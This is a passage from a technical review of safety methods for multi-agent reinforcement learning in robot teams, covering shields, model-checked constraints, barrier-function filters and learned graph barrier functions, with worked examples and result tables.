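In principle, the epigraph form avoids this objection because it limits the worst violation at any step rather than averaging over agents or time. In practice, Def-MARL reached about 98% safe agents with its usual margin. That may be enough for a warehouse robot that bumps softly into a shelf, but not for a car. Kushwaha and colleagues write that limits that must hold at every step are challenging for learning, and that engineers often enforce them with a safety filter outside the policy.

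## Filters that correct unsafe actions before they are executed

Constrained learning relies on a trained network to keep each action safe, but nobody can check the network in every possible state. Proponents of filters therefore argue that safety should not depend on what the policy has learned. They build a safety filter before training begins and pass every action through it from the first training step, so a badly trained policy wastes time but does not cause a crash.

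ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, tested a simpler remedy, raising the penalty for collisions until the agents stop colliding. Two agents had to cross small grid maps, each to its own target. When the agents learned independently, a higher penalty did not reliably end the collisions, and it lengthened their routes. On two of the four maps, they learned to give up on their targets. CQ-learning, a better algorithm in which an agent takes the other into account only where conflicts arise, still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions per map in the evaluation after training.

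### Shields

Their alternative is a shield, a filter that software derives from a logical specification and an abstract model. The specification is written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "two agents are never in the same cell". The model only has to describe how joint actions change the features that matter for safety, such as the distance between agents when the goal is to avoid collisions on a grid. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that the model for a search-and-rescue team could be built from low-resolution satellite images, though the team would still have to learn the details of the terrain.

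The software combines the two in a game. In each round, the environment produces an observation and the shield chooses a joint action. The shield loses if the team ever enters an unsafe state. Solving the game yields the winning region, the set of all states from which the shield can keep the team safe forever, which is the discrete counterpart of a forward invariant set. During and after training, the shield allows a joint action if it leads to a state in the winning region. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and each agent whose action it changed receives a penalty to learn from.

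In one of the paper's examples, two agents stand in a row of six cells, blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4. Each can move left, stay or move right, which makes nine joint actions:

| | Orange moves left | Orange stays | Orange moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue moves left** | safe | safe | safe |
| **Blue stays** | collision | safe | safe |
| **Blue moves right** | collision | collision | safe |

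If blue stays and orange proposes to move left, the shield makes both stay and penalises orange. The specification lists the three collisions in the table and forbids the agents from sharing a cell. It doesn't list the case where both agents step into a single empty cell between them, but the game still excludes it because the joint action leads to a state outside the winning region.

### One shield, several shields or one per agent

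A central shield permits all six safe joint actions, but it has to cover the whole team at once. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and four have 625, and the number of joint positions grows just as fast. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their maps. With two agents, there were no collisions over ten independent runs, and on three of the four maps CQ-learning found shorter routes with the shield than without it. They suggest that unsafe actions can destabilise learning, so removing them may help.

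Their factored shields divide the map instead. In the example, one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 to 6, and each checks only the agents in its own cells. Orange can move from cell 4 to cell 3 only if the second shield allows it to leave and the first allows it to join. If blue stays in cell 3, the first shield blocks the move and orange must stay in cell 4. Because the move can be blocked, the second shield keeps other agents out of cell 4 until orange has left.

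These border rules made routes somewhat longer than under the central shield on all four maps, for example 14.0 steps instead of 12.0 on one of them. But the factored version could handle four agents. In two navigation tasks, four agents without a shield collided about 207 and 14,419 times over 20,000 training episodes, and with factored shields they never collided. In the task with more collisions, the unshielded agents earned more reward than the shielded ones. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divided the maps by hand. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding* proposes shields that split and merge as the situation changes, so that fixed borders do not make the agents overcautious.

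Both central and factored shields require agents to report their intended actions before they act. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent its own shield, which checks that agent's action without access to the others' intended actions. This is safe only if every combination of individually permitted actions is safe. According to *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), their construction ensures this by starting from one joint action known to be safe and adding actions to each agent's permitted set as long as all the resulting combinations stay safe. Each agent must also be able to determine its shield's next state from its own observation.

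In the row of cells, the construction can start with both agents staying. Blue may add "left" and orange may add "right", because all four combinations are safe. Blue can't add "right", because it would collide with orange if orange stayed, and orange can't add "left" for the same reason. The agents end up with four of the six safe joint actions. They lose the two in which both move in the same direction, because those are safe only if the agent in front moves.

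Losing these coordinated moves may matter little in practice. Melcer and colleagues found that decentralised shields performed comparably to central ones in several tasks. Melcer (2024) reports in a poster that shielded agents had no collisions during training or evaluation in grid worlds, including one where the agents had momentum, while unshielded agents had thousands during training. A column of trucks would lose more, because the trucks are meant to drive close behind one another.

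*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding* recovers some of these moves by preparing several contracts, each a set of local obligations that guarantees the team's safety if all agents follow it. In the example, one contract could require blue to move left, so that orange could use all three of its actions. Learning then selects the contract that yields the most reward. Every contract has already passed the safety check, so a poor choice reduces reward but not safety.

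Early multi-agent shields also relied on the assumption that all agents observe the same information, which fails when, for example, a shelf blocks one robot's view. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) extends shielding to agents with different observations.

### Constraints from model checking

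A shield blocks any action that could lead to an unsafe state. This is too strict for tasks that involve unavoidable risk, such as inspecting a reactor building where radiation may damage the robots. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (Riley, 2022) addresses such tasks with Assured Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning, which limits the probability of harm.

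The method has four stages. An expert first collects what is known about the places, goals, costs and hazards. The second stage turns this knowledge into a coarse model, in which a step might be a move from one room to another. In the third stage, a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities of outcomes in such a model, searches for plans that meet the requirements. It returns several, none of which can be improved in one respect, such as risk, without getting worse in another, such as battery use. The expert picks one. The fourth stage removes every action that conflicts with the chosen plan, and the robots learn using the remaining actions. Unlike a shield, the method needs no monitor after training.

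In one case study, two simulated robots had to visit eight points, two of which were in an irradiated zone, three times each while keeping the probability of damage at or below 10%. With the constraints, the risk stayed at about 7% through all 300 training episodes in each of five runs, whereas without them it fluctuated and repeatedly exceeded the limit, even late in training and despite a penalty for damage. The constrained robots conserved less battery for roughly the first 200 episodes and then improved sharply. On another map with a 20% limit, Riley used three different learning algorithms, and none ever exceeded the limit.

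These percentages are only as accurate as the expert's estimates of the hazards, and Riley says that the assurance is void if the initial knowledge is wrong. One extension lets the robots reuse part of what they have learned when someone corrects the model, and another updates the constraints during operation if the robots can perceive the hazards. The hazards in Riley's case studies are radiation, surveillance cameras and unstable ground, which all stay in one place, so the results provide little evidence about pair constraints between moving robots.

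### Barrier filters for a whole team

Shields need a finite number of states and actions, whereas a real robot can be anywhere and move at any speed. Barrier filters handle this by calculating the permitted actions from h at every step. In the general form that Garg and colleagues give, applied to each pair of robots, the central filter of Wang, Ames and Egerstedt chooses the team's commands u₁, …, uₙ as follows:

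minimise ‖u₁ − u₁,nom‖² + … + ‖uₙ − uₙ,nom‖²
subject to dhᵢⱼ/dt ≥ −α(hᵢⱼ) for every pair i, j.

Here hᵢⱼ is the safety function of the pair, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In continuous time, α plays the role of γ by reducing the rate at which hᵢⱼ may fall as the pair nears its limit.

Solving for all the robots at once matters because correcting one command can require correcting another. Suppose robots A, B and C stand in a line at 0, 2 and 4 m, with a minimum distance of 1 m. In discrete steps with γ = 0.2, each gap may shrink by at most 0.2 m in the next step. The proposed commands would move A 0.8 m towards B and keep B and C still. The smallest total correction lets A advance 0.47 m and moves B 0.27 m and C 0.07 m in the same direction, even though C was 4 m away from A. If each robot instead had a fixed half of every allowance, A could advance only 0.1 m, and the others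 would not move. Local filters that split the allowance this way avoid the need for a central computer, but here they reduce A's advance by more than three quarters compared with the joint solution.

Garg and colleagues describe two ways of building local filters. A designer can split a central safety function among the robots, or start with one safety function per pair of robots and have each robot satisfy the constraints from every pair it belongs to. Either way, each robot must assume something about its neighbours' behaviour, for example that they keep their current velocity or that they also avoid collisions. Each additional neighbour adds a constraint, and the motors have limits, so the program may have no solution.

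A learned policy can supply the nominal commands. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) first trains a policy for the task alone and freezes it, then trains a second network whose output is added to the policy's action. The training data come from running the agents and solving a barrier quadratic program in each recorded state. The network learns to reproduce the solver's corrected actions, so the finished controller no longer needs a solver. The network also learns the barrier function h. Training pushes h above zero in safe states and below zero in unsafe ones, and penalises any step that breaks the barrier condition. Unsafe moments are rare, so they are stored separately and make up a fixed share of each training batch.

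They tested it on a task where agents spread out over landmarks without coming too close to each other or to the edge of the area:

| Method | Violation rate | Landmarks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 31.2% | 84.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| Learned correction | 3.3% | 82.9% |
| MACPO | 2.3% | 72.7% |

The correction is worthwhile because it removes about nine tenths of the violations with little loss in task performance. Deng and colleagues describe the method as guaranteeing zero violations, but the reported rate is 3.3%. A solver's answer satisfies the constraints whenever a solution exists, but a network that imitates the solver only approximates that answer and can therefore violate them. It is also unclear what the 3.3% measures, since the text defines the violation rate as one minus the arrival rate, which would be 17%. The task policy also learns without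 a filter, so the method provides no protection during that training.

### Projection instead of optimisation

A filter that solves a quadratic program at every step also slows training, because training takes a very large number of steps. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* replaces the quadratic program with a formula. In its method, HMM, the safety condition is h ≤ 0, so this report reverses the signs below to match its earlier convention.

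HMM first turns the inequality h(s) ≥ 0 into an equation by adding a slack variable μ:

h(s) − μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0.

On this equation μ is simply the current safety margin. All combinations of s and μ that satisfy it make up the constraint manifold, and a robot that never leaves the manifold is always safe. The controller treats μ as if it had a motor of its own, with a virtual command w:

dμ/dt = α(μ) w, where α(μ) = exp(βμ) − 1 and β is a positive constant.

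Since α(0) = 0, μ changes more slowly as it approaches zero, and it never reaches zero as long as w stays within fixed bounds. If w can't fall below −1, then dh/dt ≥ −α(h), which is again the barrier condition, but the controller finds an action that meets it in a different way.

The system stays on the manifold only if h and μ change at the same rate. For each constraint, this condition gives one linear equation in the robot's command and w, and a standard matrix formula gives the solutions directly. The controller sums three terms. The first cancels changes in h that the robot does not cause, such as those from a neighbour's approach. The second returns the system to the manifold after small numerical errors. The third carries out the nominal action, restricted to directions that keep the equations true.

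Take a robot whose command sets its speed directly and whose policy proposes to approach a stationary robot at 1 m/s. If h is the distance minus the minimum, the last term gives a speed of α/√(1 + α²) m/s. With β = 1, it compares with a quadratic program that uses the same α as follows:

| Distance above the minimum | Speed after projection | Speed after quadratic program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
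| 1 m | 0.86 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.54 m/s | 0.65 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.11 m/s |

The projection slows the robot a little earlier than a quadratic program does, because it scales the action down gradually, whereas the quadratic program changes the action only once it breaks a limit. But HMM trained 14.4 times as fast as a version with a quadratic program on the same hardware, which cuts the estimated training time from about 137 hours to 9.4.

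The formula keeps robots apart but can't plan a route round a blockage, so HMM adds a learned upper level. Every eight steps, each agent's policy picks a nearby position as a subgoal. A simple fixed controller steers the agent towards it, and the projection corrects the resulting action. The lower level doesn't learn, so the same joint subgoals have the same consequences throughout training. This removes one source of instability, but another remains because each agent's teammates still change how they choose their subgoals.

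The paper separates the contributions of the two levels in simulation. The first figure in each cell is the share of agents that stayed safe for the whole run, and the second is the share that also reached their goals:

| Task | No filter | Projection only | Projection and learned subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a set of goals | 32% / 32% | 97.6% / 49% | 99.8% / 87% |
| Forming a line | 33% / 33% | 96.9% / 48% | 99.7% / 86% |
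| Fixed goals, car-like steering | 61% / 59% | 97.2% / 55% | 98.6% / 65% |
| Drones with linear dynamics | 74% / 40% | 99.6% / 43% | 99.8% / 94% |

In these experiments, the projection accounted for most of the safety and learning for most of the task performance, but safety also depended slightly on what the policy had learned. In the first task, learning cut the share of unsafe agents from 2.4% to about 0.2%, presumably because good subgoals keep agents out of the tight spots where the projection fails.

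HMM also transferred well to larger teams. The policies were trained with 3 agents and 3 obstacles, or 6 obstacles in the drone tasks, and then run with up to 21 agents or obstacles. The share of safe agents stayed close to 100%, while it fell markedly for the learned alternatives. The map stayed the same size, so the agents had less room. In that respect the test was harder than Def-MARL's, which kept the density constant. One reason HMM transferred well is that each projection considers only the three nearest agents or obstacles, regardless of the total. The share of runs with an unsafe agent can still be higher than the share of unsafe agents. If 0.2% of agents were unsafe in a team of 21, up to 4% of runs would contain at least one.

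### What the projection's guarantee assumes

The paper proves that, in continuous time and with a fixed set of neighbours, a team in which every agent uses the projection stays safe forever if it starts on the manifold. A real controller acts in steps, and an agent's three nearest neighbours change as it moves, so a new neighbour may already be too close. The paper gives both as reasons why up to 2% of agents were unsafe in its experiments, along with errors in estimating the neighbours' states. The projection also considers three neighbours, although, as noted earlier, a robot in the plane can have no more than two constraints at their limit at once.

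To cancel the effect of its neighbours' movement, an agent must also know how that movement changes h. The theorem assumes the agent knows its neighbours' positions and velocities. In these tasks, however, the safe distance includes a braking margin that grows with the square of the closing speed, so the change in h also depends on the neighbours' accelerations. For robots with momentum, acceleration is the action each one is choosing, so two neighbours would each need the other's action before they could calculate their own. They could use the accelerations from the previous step, but the theorem doesn't cover the resulting error.

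Removing the braking margin would not solve this. Acceleration affects the distance only after changing the velocity, so an equation based on distance alone would not contain the robot's command, and the formula could not correct that command.

The margin between two agents also depends on both of them braking. Motor limits are another weakness. A quadratic program can include them as constraints, but the projection formula cannot, and the underlying theorem assumes that a suitable command within the limits exists.

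### Accurate models and timid agents

Critics object that a filter makes safety depend on the accuracy of its model instead of on the policy. For example, a shield based on a model in which an agent can always stop within one step can allow an action that leads to a collision when a wet floor increases the stopping distance.

A shield can use a coarse model, as long as the model includes every movement that the robots can really make. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their navigation experiments by restricting the agents to positions on a fine grid, so that the shield's model matched the simulator. The agents never collided, which confirms that the method works as proved but doesn't show how well it works with a wrong model. Garg and colleagues warn that a coarse model can make a shield conservative, while the computation needed for a finer one grows exponentially.

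Another approach is to learn the filter. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, does this for cooperative agents that can observe everything, without a model or a specification. Shields can then be used where nobody can write down a model, but the original argument for them is weaker because safety still depends on a learned component, which is now the shield.

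The evidence on timidity is more favourable to filters. With a central shield, CQ-learning found shorter routes on three of four maps and a route about one step longer on the fourth. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the most cautious method was MACPO, which has no filter. The clearest loss was with HMM's car-like vehicles, where the projection without learned subgoals reduced the share of agents that arrived safely from 59% to 55%. Learned subgoals raised it to 65%, so a policy that trains with the filter in place can make up for some of the filter's caution.

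Filters can also intervene later. Garg and colleagues describe model predictive shielding, which keeps a backup manoeuvre ready, such as braking to a stop. The filter simulates the proposed action and allows it if the backup could still bring the robots to safety afterwards. In an early form, one robot in danger forced the whole team to brake. A multi-agent version switches only the robots that need it to the backup, but it requires a central computer to identify which robots those are.

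## Safety functions learned together with the controller

A barrier filter needs a function h, but nobody knows how to write one for most teams of agents. According to Garg and colleagues, engineers can build h from distances when the robots have simple dynamics, and an optimiser can search for h when the equations of motion are polynomial. The computation for that search grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomials. Motor limits are also hard to build into a handmade function, so there may be no action that meets the filter's condition. Some researchers therefore train one neural network to serve as h and another to serve as the policy at the same time.

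Learning can also reduce computing time. *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares a learned controller with a handmade barrier filter. For 32 drones, the filter would need 36 seconds per step, or about 70 hours for one test run of 7,000 steps. The learned controller finished a run in about 200 seconds.

### Three conditions and three penalties

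In Qin and colleagues' method, each agent i has a function hᵢ of its own state and the states of the neighbours it can observe. This function must be nonnegative in every starting state and negative in every dangerous state. Wherever it is nonnegative, it must also meet the barrier condition dhᵢ/dt ≥ −α(hᵢ). Training turns each condition into a penalty and minimises the total:

sum over starting states of max(0, m − hᵢ)
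\+ sum over dangerous states of max(0, m + hᵢ)
\+ sum over states with hᵢ ≥ 0 of max(0, m − dhᵢ/dt − α(hᵢ)).

The margin m is 0.01, so a penalty disappears only when the network meets the condition by at least that amount. Garg and colleagues warn that without a margin, training could produce a function that is close to zero everywhere.

Suppose α(h) = h. A starting state with h = 0.5 adds nothing to the first sum. A dangerous state to which the network wrongly assigns h = 0.2 adds 0.21 to the second. If h is 0.3 and falling by 1 per second because two robots are approaching each other quickly, that state adds 0.01 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.71 to the third. Training can reduce this last penalty by changing the policy, so that the robots slow down, or by changing h, so that fast approaches count as unsafe. In the second case, the policy must avoid such approaches. Qin and colleagues plotted a function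 learned for two drones, and it was negative when the drones were closing in on each other quickly, even if they were not yet too close. The network had learned something like the braking margin that engineers derive by hand for robots with momentum.

The first penalty rules out functions that are negative everywhere, which would satisfy the other two conditions but have an empty safe set. Garg and colleagues note that nobody knows the true forward invariant set in advance, so researchers have to approximate the safe examples, for instance with starting states or states where all distances are large.

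None of these penalties moves an agent toward its goal, so Qin and colleagues add a fourth, with a weight of 0.1, for deviating from a conventional controller that steers straight to the goal. According to Garg and colleagues, the safety and goal penalties conflict, and training often produces a controller that performs well but is unsafe, or the reverse.

The algorithm collects training data by running all agents together under their current policies, with random actions 5% of the time, and repeats this after each update. It measures dhᵢ/dt by comparing hᵢ before and after a short simulated step, so the measurement includes the neighbours' movements. It then adjusts both networks by tracing the penalties back through the equations of motion, which requires a model. It needs far less data than the model-free algorithms in Qin and colleagues' comparison, which were given a thousand times as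 many training examples. Because both networks start out untrained, the learned function offers no protection early in training, unlike a filter that exists beforehand.

### Why neighbours are enough

Qin and colleagues show that a team doesn't need a single function of the joint state, which would quickly become too large to learn. If hᵢ stays nonnegative, agent i never gets too close to any neighbour, so if every hᵢ stays nonnegative, no two agents get too close. The smallest hᵢ is then a barrier function for the team, although no agent has to compute it.

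Each agent still depends on its neighbours, because their movements change its hᵢ. Qin and colleagues describe the functions as a contract under which an agent can rely on its neighbours' behaviour because they follow the same conditions. The proof assumes that every agent follows these conditions.

The number of neighbours changes as agents move, but an ordinary neural network takes an input of fixed length. Qin and colleagues' networks therefore compute a list of features for each neighbour and keep only the largest value of each feature across all neighbours. The result has the same length for two neighbours as for twenty, and the order of the neighbours doesn't affect it. After training the networks with eight agents, the researchers could copy them to any number of agents.

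They also added a correction during execution. If the policy's action breaks the learned barrier condition, the agent adjusts the action in small steps until it meets the condition or runs out of attempts. The safety rates for simulated drones in two environments were:

| Environment | 8 drones | 32 drones | 1,024 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, with correction | 99.99% | 99.87% | 99.56% |
| Maze, without correction | 99.99% | 98.69% | 97.41% |
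| Tunnel, with correction | 99.98% | 99.88% | 99.46% |
| Tunnel, without correction | 99.92% | 98.66% | 97.27% |

With 1,024 drones, the correction was active in about one in six steps. It removed roughly four fifths of the remaining unsafe time, so the learned h contained useful safety information that the policy had not fully learned.

These rates are averages over time. An agent that is too close to another for 10 steps out of 1,000 counts as 99% safe here, but as unsafe in the experiments with Def-MARL and the constraint-manifold method, which require safety throughout the run. A rate of 99.56% with 1,024 drones means that, on average, four or five of them are too close to something at any given time.

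### Graphs and a changing neighbourhood

Keeping the largest feature can make hᵢ jump when a new neighbour comes into sensing range, because the largest value can change suddenly. The continuous-time proof requires hᵢ to change smoothly, so the proof would not hold if hᵢ fell suddenly from 0.3 to −0.1, even if nothing dangerous had happened.

Zhang, Garg and Fan use a graph control barrier function (GCBF) in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023). Agents are the nodes of a graph, and an edge connects an agent to everything within its sensing range. The network computes features for each edge, such as relative position, and combines them in a weighted sum. Another part of the network, called attention, sets the weights, which are positive and add up to 1. For example, if two neighbours have attention scores of 3 and 0, their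 weights are 95% and 5%. A third neighbour with a score of −4 gets less than 0.1%, so it barely changes the sum. If training gives low scores to agents near the limit of the sensing range, they can enter or leave it without a noticeable jump in the barrier function's value, h.

The barrier condition for one agent depends on its neighbours' actions, so Zhang, Garg and Fan train a policy network that takes the graph and a nominal action and outputs a safe action without receiving the neighbours' planned actions.

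In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) extended this work and proved that a single GCBF can ensure safety in a team of any size. Their agents can use point clouds from a laser scanner (lidar) instead of exact obstacle positions. In hardware experiments, a swarm of drones exchanged positions and docked on a moving target without collisions. Garg and colleagues report that distributed barriers trained with at most a few tens of agents have worked in simulations with thousands.

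GCBF+ also changed how training examples are obtained. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) adopts and describes its procedure. The algorithm simulates the current policy from each state for a fixed number of steps, then labels the state safe if no collision follows and unsafe if one does. States that fit neither label stay unlabelled. This gives the network many more safe examples than starting states alone, and it labels a state unsafe before the collision happens.

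The labels depend on the length of the simulation. Wang, Shu and colleagues use 32 steps of 0.03 seconds, or 0.96 seconds in total. Suppose two robots are 6 m apart, are closing at 5 m/s, must stay 1 m apart and can each brake at 1 m/s². After 0.96 seconds at full speed they are still 1.2 m apart, so the state is labelled safe, even though they need 6.25 m to stop and have only 5 m. The penalty on the barrier condition can still correct the error if training visits the states that follow. A one-second simulation may be long enough for small drones that can sense only a metre ahead, but faster machines would need a longer one.

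The labels also depend on the policy. If the current policy crashes from a state where a better one could avoid crashing, the algorithm labels that state unsafe until the policy improves.

### Learning without a model or a nominal controller

GCBF+ needs known equations of motion and a nominal controller that can already do the task. Robots that have to push a box together may have neither. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) removes both requirements. Its algorithm, DGPPO, works in discrete time and learns both the barrier function and how to do the task from simulated experience.

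It gets the barrier function from a simple observation. Take the current policy and define h(s) as the smallest safety margin that an agent will have from now on if everyone follows that policy. Suppose an agent's distance above the minimum develops like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin now | 0.9 m | 0.5 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 0.8 m |
| Smallest margin from now on | 0.2 m | 0.2 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 0.8 m |

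The values in the second row never fall, because each is a minimum over the remaining moments and each step only removes one of those moments. The second row therefore meets the discrete barrier condition for any barrier rate from 0 to 1, as long as it starts at zero or above. The first row fails the condition at γ = 0.3, the value used in the experiments, which allows a margin of 0.9 m to shrink only to 0.63 m in one step. A barrier based on the current distance would therefore forbid this run, although it is safe.

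Learning h is now an ordinary prediction problem, much like training a critic. The construction works for any deterministic policy, but the safe set contains only the states from which that policy stays safe, so a poor policy may have a very small safe set.

The policy update then depends on whether a sampled action meets the barrier condition. If it does, training adjusts the policy towards lower task cost. If it doesn't, training ignores the task cost for that step and makes the action less likely. The algorithm needs only the values of h before and after the step, not the equations that connect them. Violations count separately in every state, so extra caution in one state can't offset a violation in another.

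Like constrained learning, DGPPO does not use a model. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two constrained learning methods. One penalised violations in the reward, with fixed or gradually rising weights. The other was MAPPO-Lagrangian, which they ran with different starting values and step sizes for its multiplier. They tested the methods on seven tasks in three simulators, with three agents in each task, three random seeds and 32 starting positions.

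DGPPO used the same settings in every task and always had the lowest task cost among the methods that kept close to 100% of agents safe for the whole run. As in the Def-MARL experiments, the alternatives tended to be either safe but slow or fast but unsafe, depending on their settings. Settings that worked in one task could fail in another, and a larger step size for the multiplier made training unstable. When agents had to form a line, DGPPO did well with both five and seven agents, while the rising-penalty method was mostly safe with five but not with seven.

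These results favour learning a barrier over penalising violations, at least in small teams. They don't show how DGPPO compares with MACPO, which the main comparison left out. DGPPO uses twice as many simulated steps, because it runs the policy once with random exploration to learn the task and once without to learn h. Using only the exploratory runs worsened both safety and task performance. DGPPO took about 12 hours to train, compared with 14 for the Lagrangian method and 10 for the penalty methods.

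Another experiment tested whether h needed to be learned. The researchers replaced the learned function with the current safety margin in a task where agents push a package from the inside, and the safety rate dropped by about 15%. This supports the argument against handmade functions, but the experiment tested only the simplest one. A braking margin of the kind engineers derive for double integrators would have been a stronger baseline.

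### Weighing the goal against safety

Wang, Shu and colleagues accept the graph barrier but criticize how earlier methods pursue the goal. GCBF+ corrects a fixed nominal controller one step at a time, so a robot may drive straight at a wall and get stuck. DGPPO has no nominal controller, but it weights safety against the task on a fixed schedule, which Wang, Shu and colleagues expect to make agents overcautious in crowded spaces.

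Their method, HJB-GNN, is named after the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation and the graph neural networks it uses. The equation describes the best possible behaviour over an unlimited time: the expected remaining cost must fall at exactly the rate at which the agent incurs cost now. The method learns this remaining cost, V, alongside h and the policy. For robots whose motion is linear in the command, the equation leads to a formula for the best safe action:

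action = goal term + λ × safety term.

The goal term moves the robot in the direction that lowers V, and the safety term moves it in the direction that raises h. The multiplier λ is zero if the goal term alone meets the barrier condition, and otherwise is just large enough for the condition to hold. Each agent's λ therefore changes from moment to moment with its surroundings, whereas a Lagrangian method for constrained learning typically uses one multiplier for a whole stage of training.

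For example, suppose a robot has a goal term of 1 m/s towards a stationary robot, a safety term of −0.5 m/s and α(h) = h. When h is 2 m, λ is 0 and the robot keeps its speed. At 0.5 m, λ is 1 and the robot slows to 0.5 m/s. At 0.1 m, λ is 1.8 and the robot slows to 0.1 m/s. The formula contains the neighbours' actions, so the policy network learns to imitate the formula's results from local observations.

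Wang, Shu and colleagues trained HJB-GNN with 8 agents and 8 obstacles and tested it with 256 and 1,024 agents, using double integrators and simulated drones. HJB-GNN kept more agents safe than GCBF+ and brought more of them safely to their goals, and its advantage grew with the number of obstacles. In hardware experiments, eight small drones swapped places across a circle, once with a large moving obstacle, although training had involved only static ones. A PC ran the policy and sent commands to the drones by radio.

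The method improves results, but the reason is less clear. The robot in the example above gradually stops in front of the other one, which is the deadlock the method is meant to avoid. A long-term view should help, but the network for V takes only the agent's displacement from its goal as input, so it can't represent a wall between the agent and its goal. Any detour has to come from the learned barrier or the policy network. According to the theorem, every agent eventually reaches its goal if a V with the required properties exists, but this condition is difficult to meet when the agent faces a wall.

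### What the guarantee covers

Each of these methods has a theorem guaranteeing that a team that starts where h is nonnegative stays safe if the learned h and the policies meet the conditions in every state. However, training checks these conditions only on sampled states. Even if the penalty is zero on a million samples, the conditions may fail in a region between them, and one such region can be enough to cause a collision.

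The developers of these methods acknowledge that training may not make the safety conditions hold in every state. Qin and colleagues say that they can't guarantee 100% safety, because agents may break the conditions in new states even if they met them on all training examples. Zhang and colleagues say that the DGPPO conditions are hard to meet in every state through learning. Wang, Shu and colleagues write that their training encourages the theorem's conditions to hold, and that a method to strictly enforce them is outside the scope of their work.

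The claim that one barrier works for any team size is also conditional. Zhang and colleagues prove for the discrete version that a barrier valid for a certain number of agents is valid for every larger number, provided each agent's motion depends only on its own action. That number is how many agents fit within a radius of 2R + 2d, where R is the sensing range and d is the furthest an agent can travel in one step. This is because an agent's next observation depends on agents up to R + 2d away, and their actions depend on what they see up to another R away. In the lidar tasks, R was 0.5 and each agent was 0.1 wide, so more than 300 agents would fit even if they hardly moved, but the experiments used three to seven. Transfer to large teams is more plausibly due to density, because a typical agent sees about as many neighbours as it did in training if the space grows with the team.

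Qin and colleagues offer a weaker, statistical guarantee. If the networks meet all the conditions on a set of independent training runs, the probability that a new run breaks them is very likely to be below a bound. For suitable classes of networks, this bound shrinks as the number of training runs grows. It contains an unspecified constant, so engineers can't calculate its value. It also applies only if new runs resemble the training runs. Each policy update changes where the agents go, so the algorithm keeps collecting new data. Qin and colleagues leave a full analysis of this process to future work.

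Correcting actions during execution doesn't guarantee safety either. The correction makes an action conform to the learned h, so if h is positive in a state that leads to a crash, the correction may steer the agent into the crash.

### What verification can do

In principle, a program could check a trained network in all states at once. Garg and colleagues describe tools that do this for single-agent systems, including some that verify barrier functions. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case, and they consider it generally intractable for networks with more than a few hundred neurons. As of their 2023 survey, nobody had applied these tools to multi-agent systems.

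Verification is harder for a team. To check the barrier condition for one agent with three neighbours, a verifier has to represent the policies of all four agents as well as h. The relative positions and velocities of three neighbours in the plane alone take 12 numbers to describe. Testing ten values of each would require a trillion combinations and still leave the states between them unchecked. The neighbourhood changes during a run, so the proof has to cover every possible number of neighbours. Agents may also receive delayed or incorrect information from one another.

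The survey from the MIT group that developed most of the methods states this weakness most clearly, saying that learned distributed barriers "cannot provide formal guarantees on the safety" of the team. Chuchu Fan co-wrote the survey, Qin and colleagues' paper, both GCBF papers and DGPPO. The group's theorems are consistent with the survey because they describe a function that meets the conditions, while the survey describes the functions that training actually produces. Wang, Shu and colleagues, in Singapore, criticise the earlier methods for deadlocks and excessive caution, but their own barrier is also unverified.

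Searching for counterexamples is more practical at this scale. An optimiser searches for states where the barrier condition fails, and developers can add any it finds to the training data. According to Garg and colleagues, most such searches are better suited to testing than to proof, and even these searches struggle to explore the joint states of a large team. Random tests provide even weaker evidence, because a few dozen runs can easily miss a rare failure.

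Alternatives such as the constraint-manifold method don't have this verification problem, because their designers write the safety function by hand and can analyze it mathematically. This is possible only for fairly simple robots, so the case for learning h applies to robots too complex for a handwritten function.

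## Safety margins that adapt to the other agents

Adaptive methods keep a hand-designed barrier function h but learn the barrier rate γ, which sets how quickly an agent may use up its safety margin. Engineers normally fix γ before the robot starts. Proponents argue that no fixed value suits every encounter, because other agents respond to how aggressively a robot moves.

Suppose robot A approaches robot B, which is waiting at a doorway. They start 4 m apart and must stay at least 1 m apart, like the two robots on a line in the introduction. B gives way to any robot that comes within 2 m, but if none has done so after three steps, B sets off itself. With γ = 0.8, A can close the gap to 1.6 m in one step, and B lets it through. With γ = 0.2, the gap is still 2.54 m after three steps, so B takes the doorway and A has to back away. If B never gives way, γ = 0.8 is worse, because A would have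 only 2 cm of margin beyond the required 1 m when B starts to move, compared with 1.54 m for γ = 0.2.

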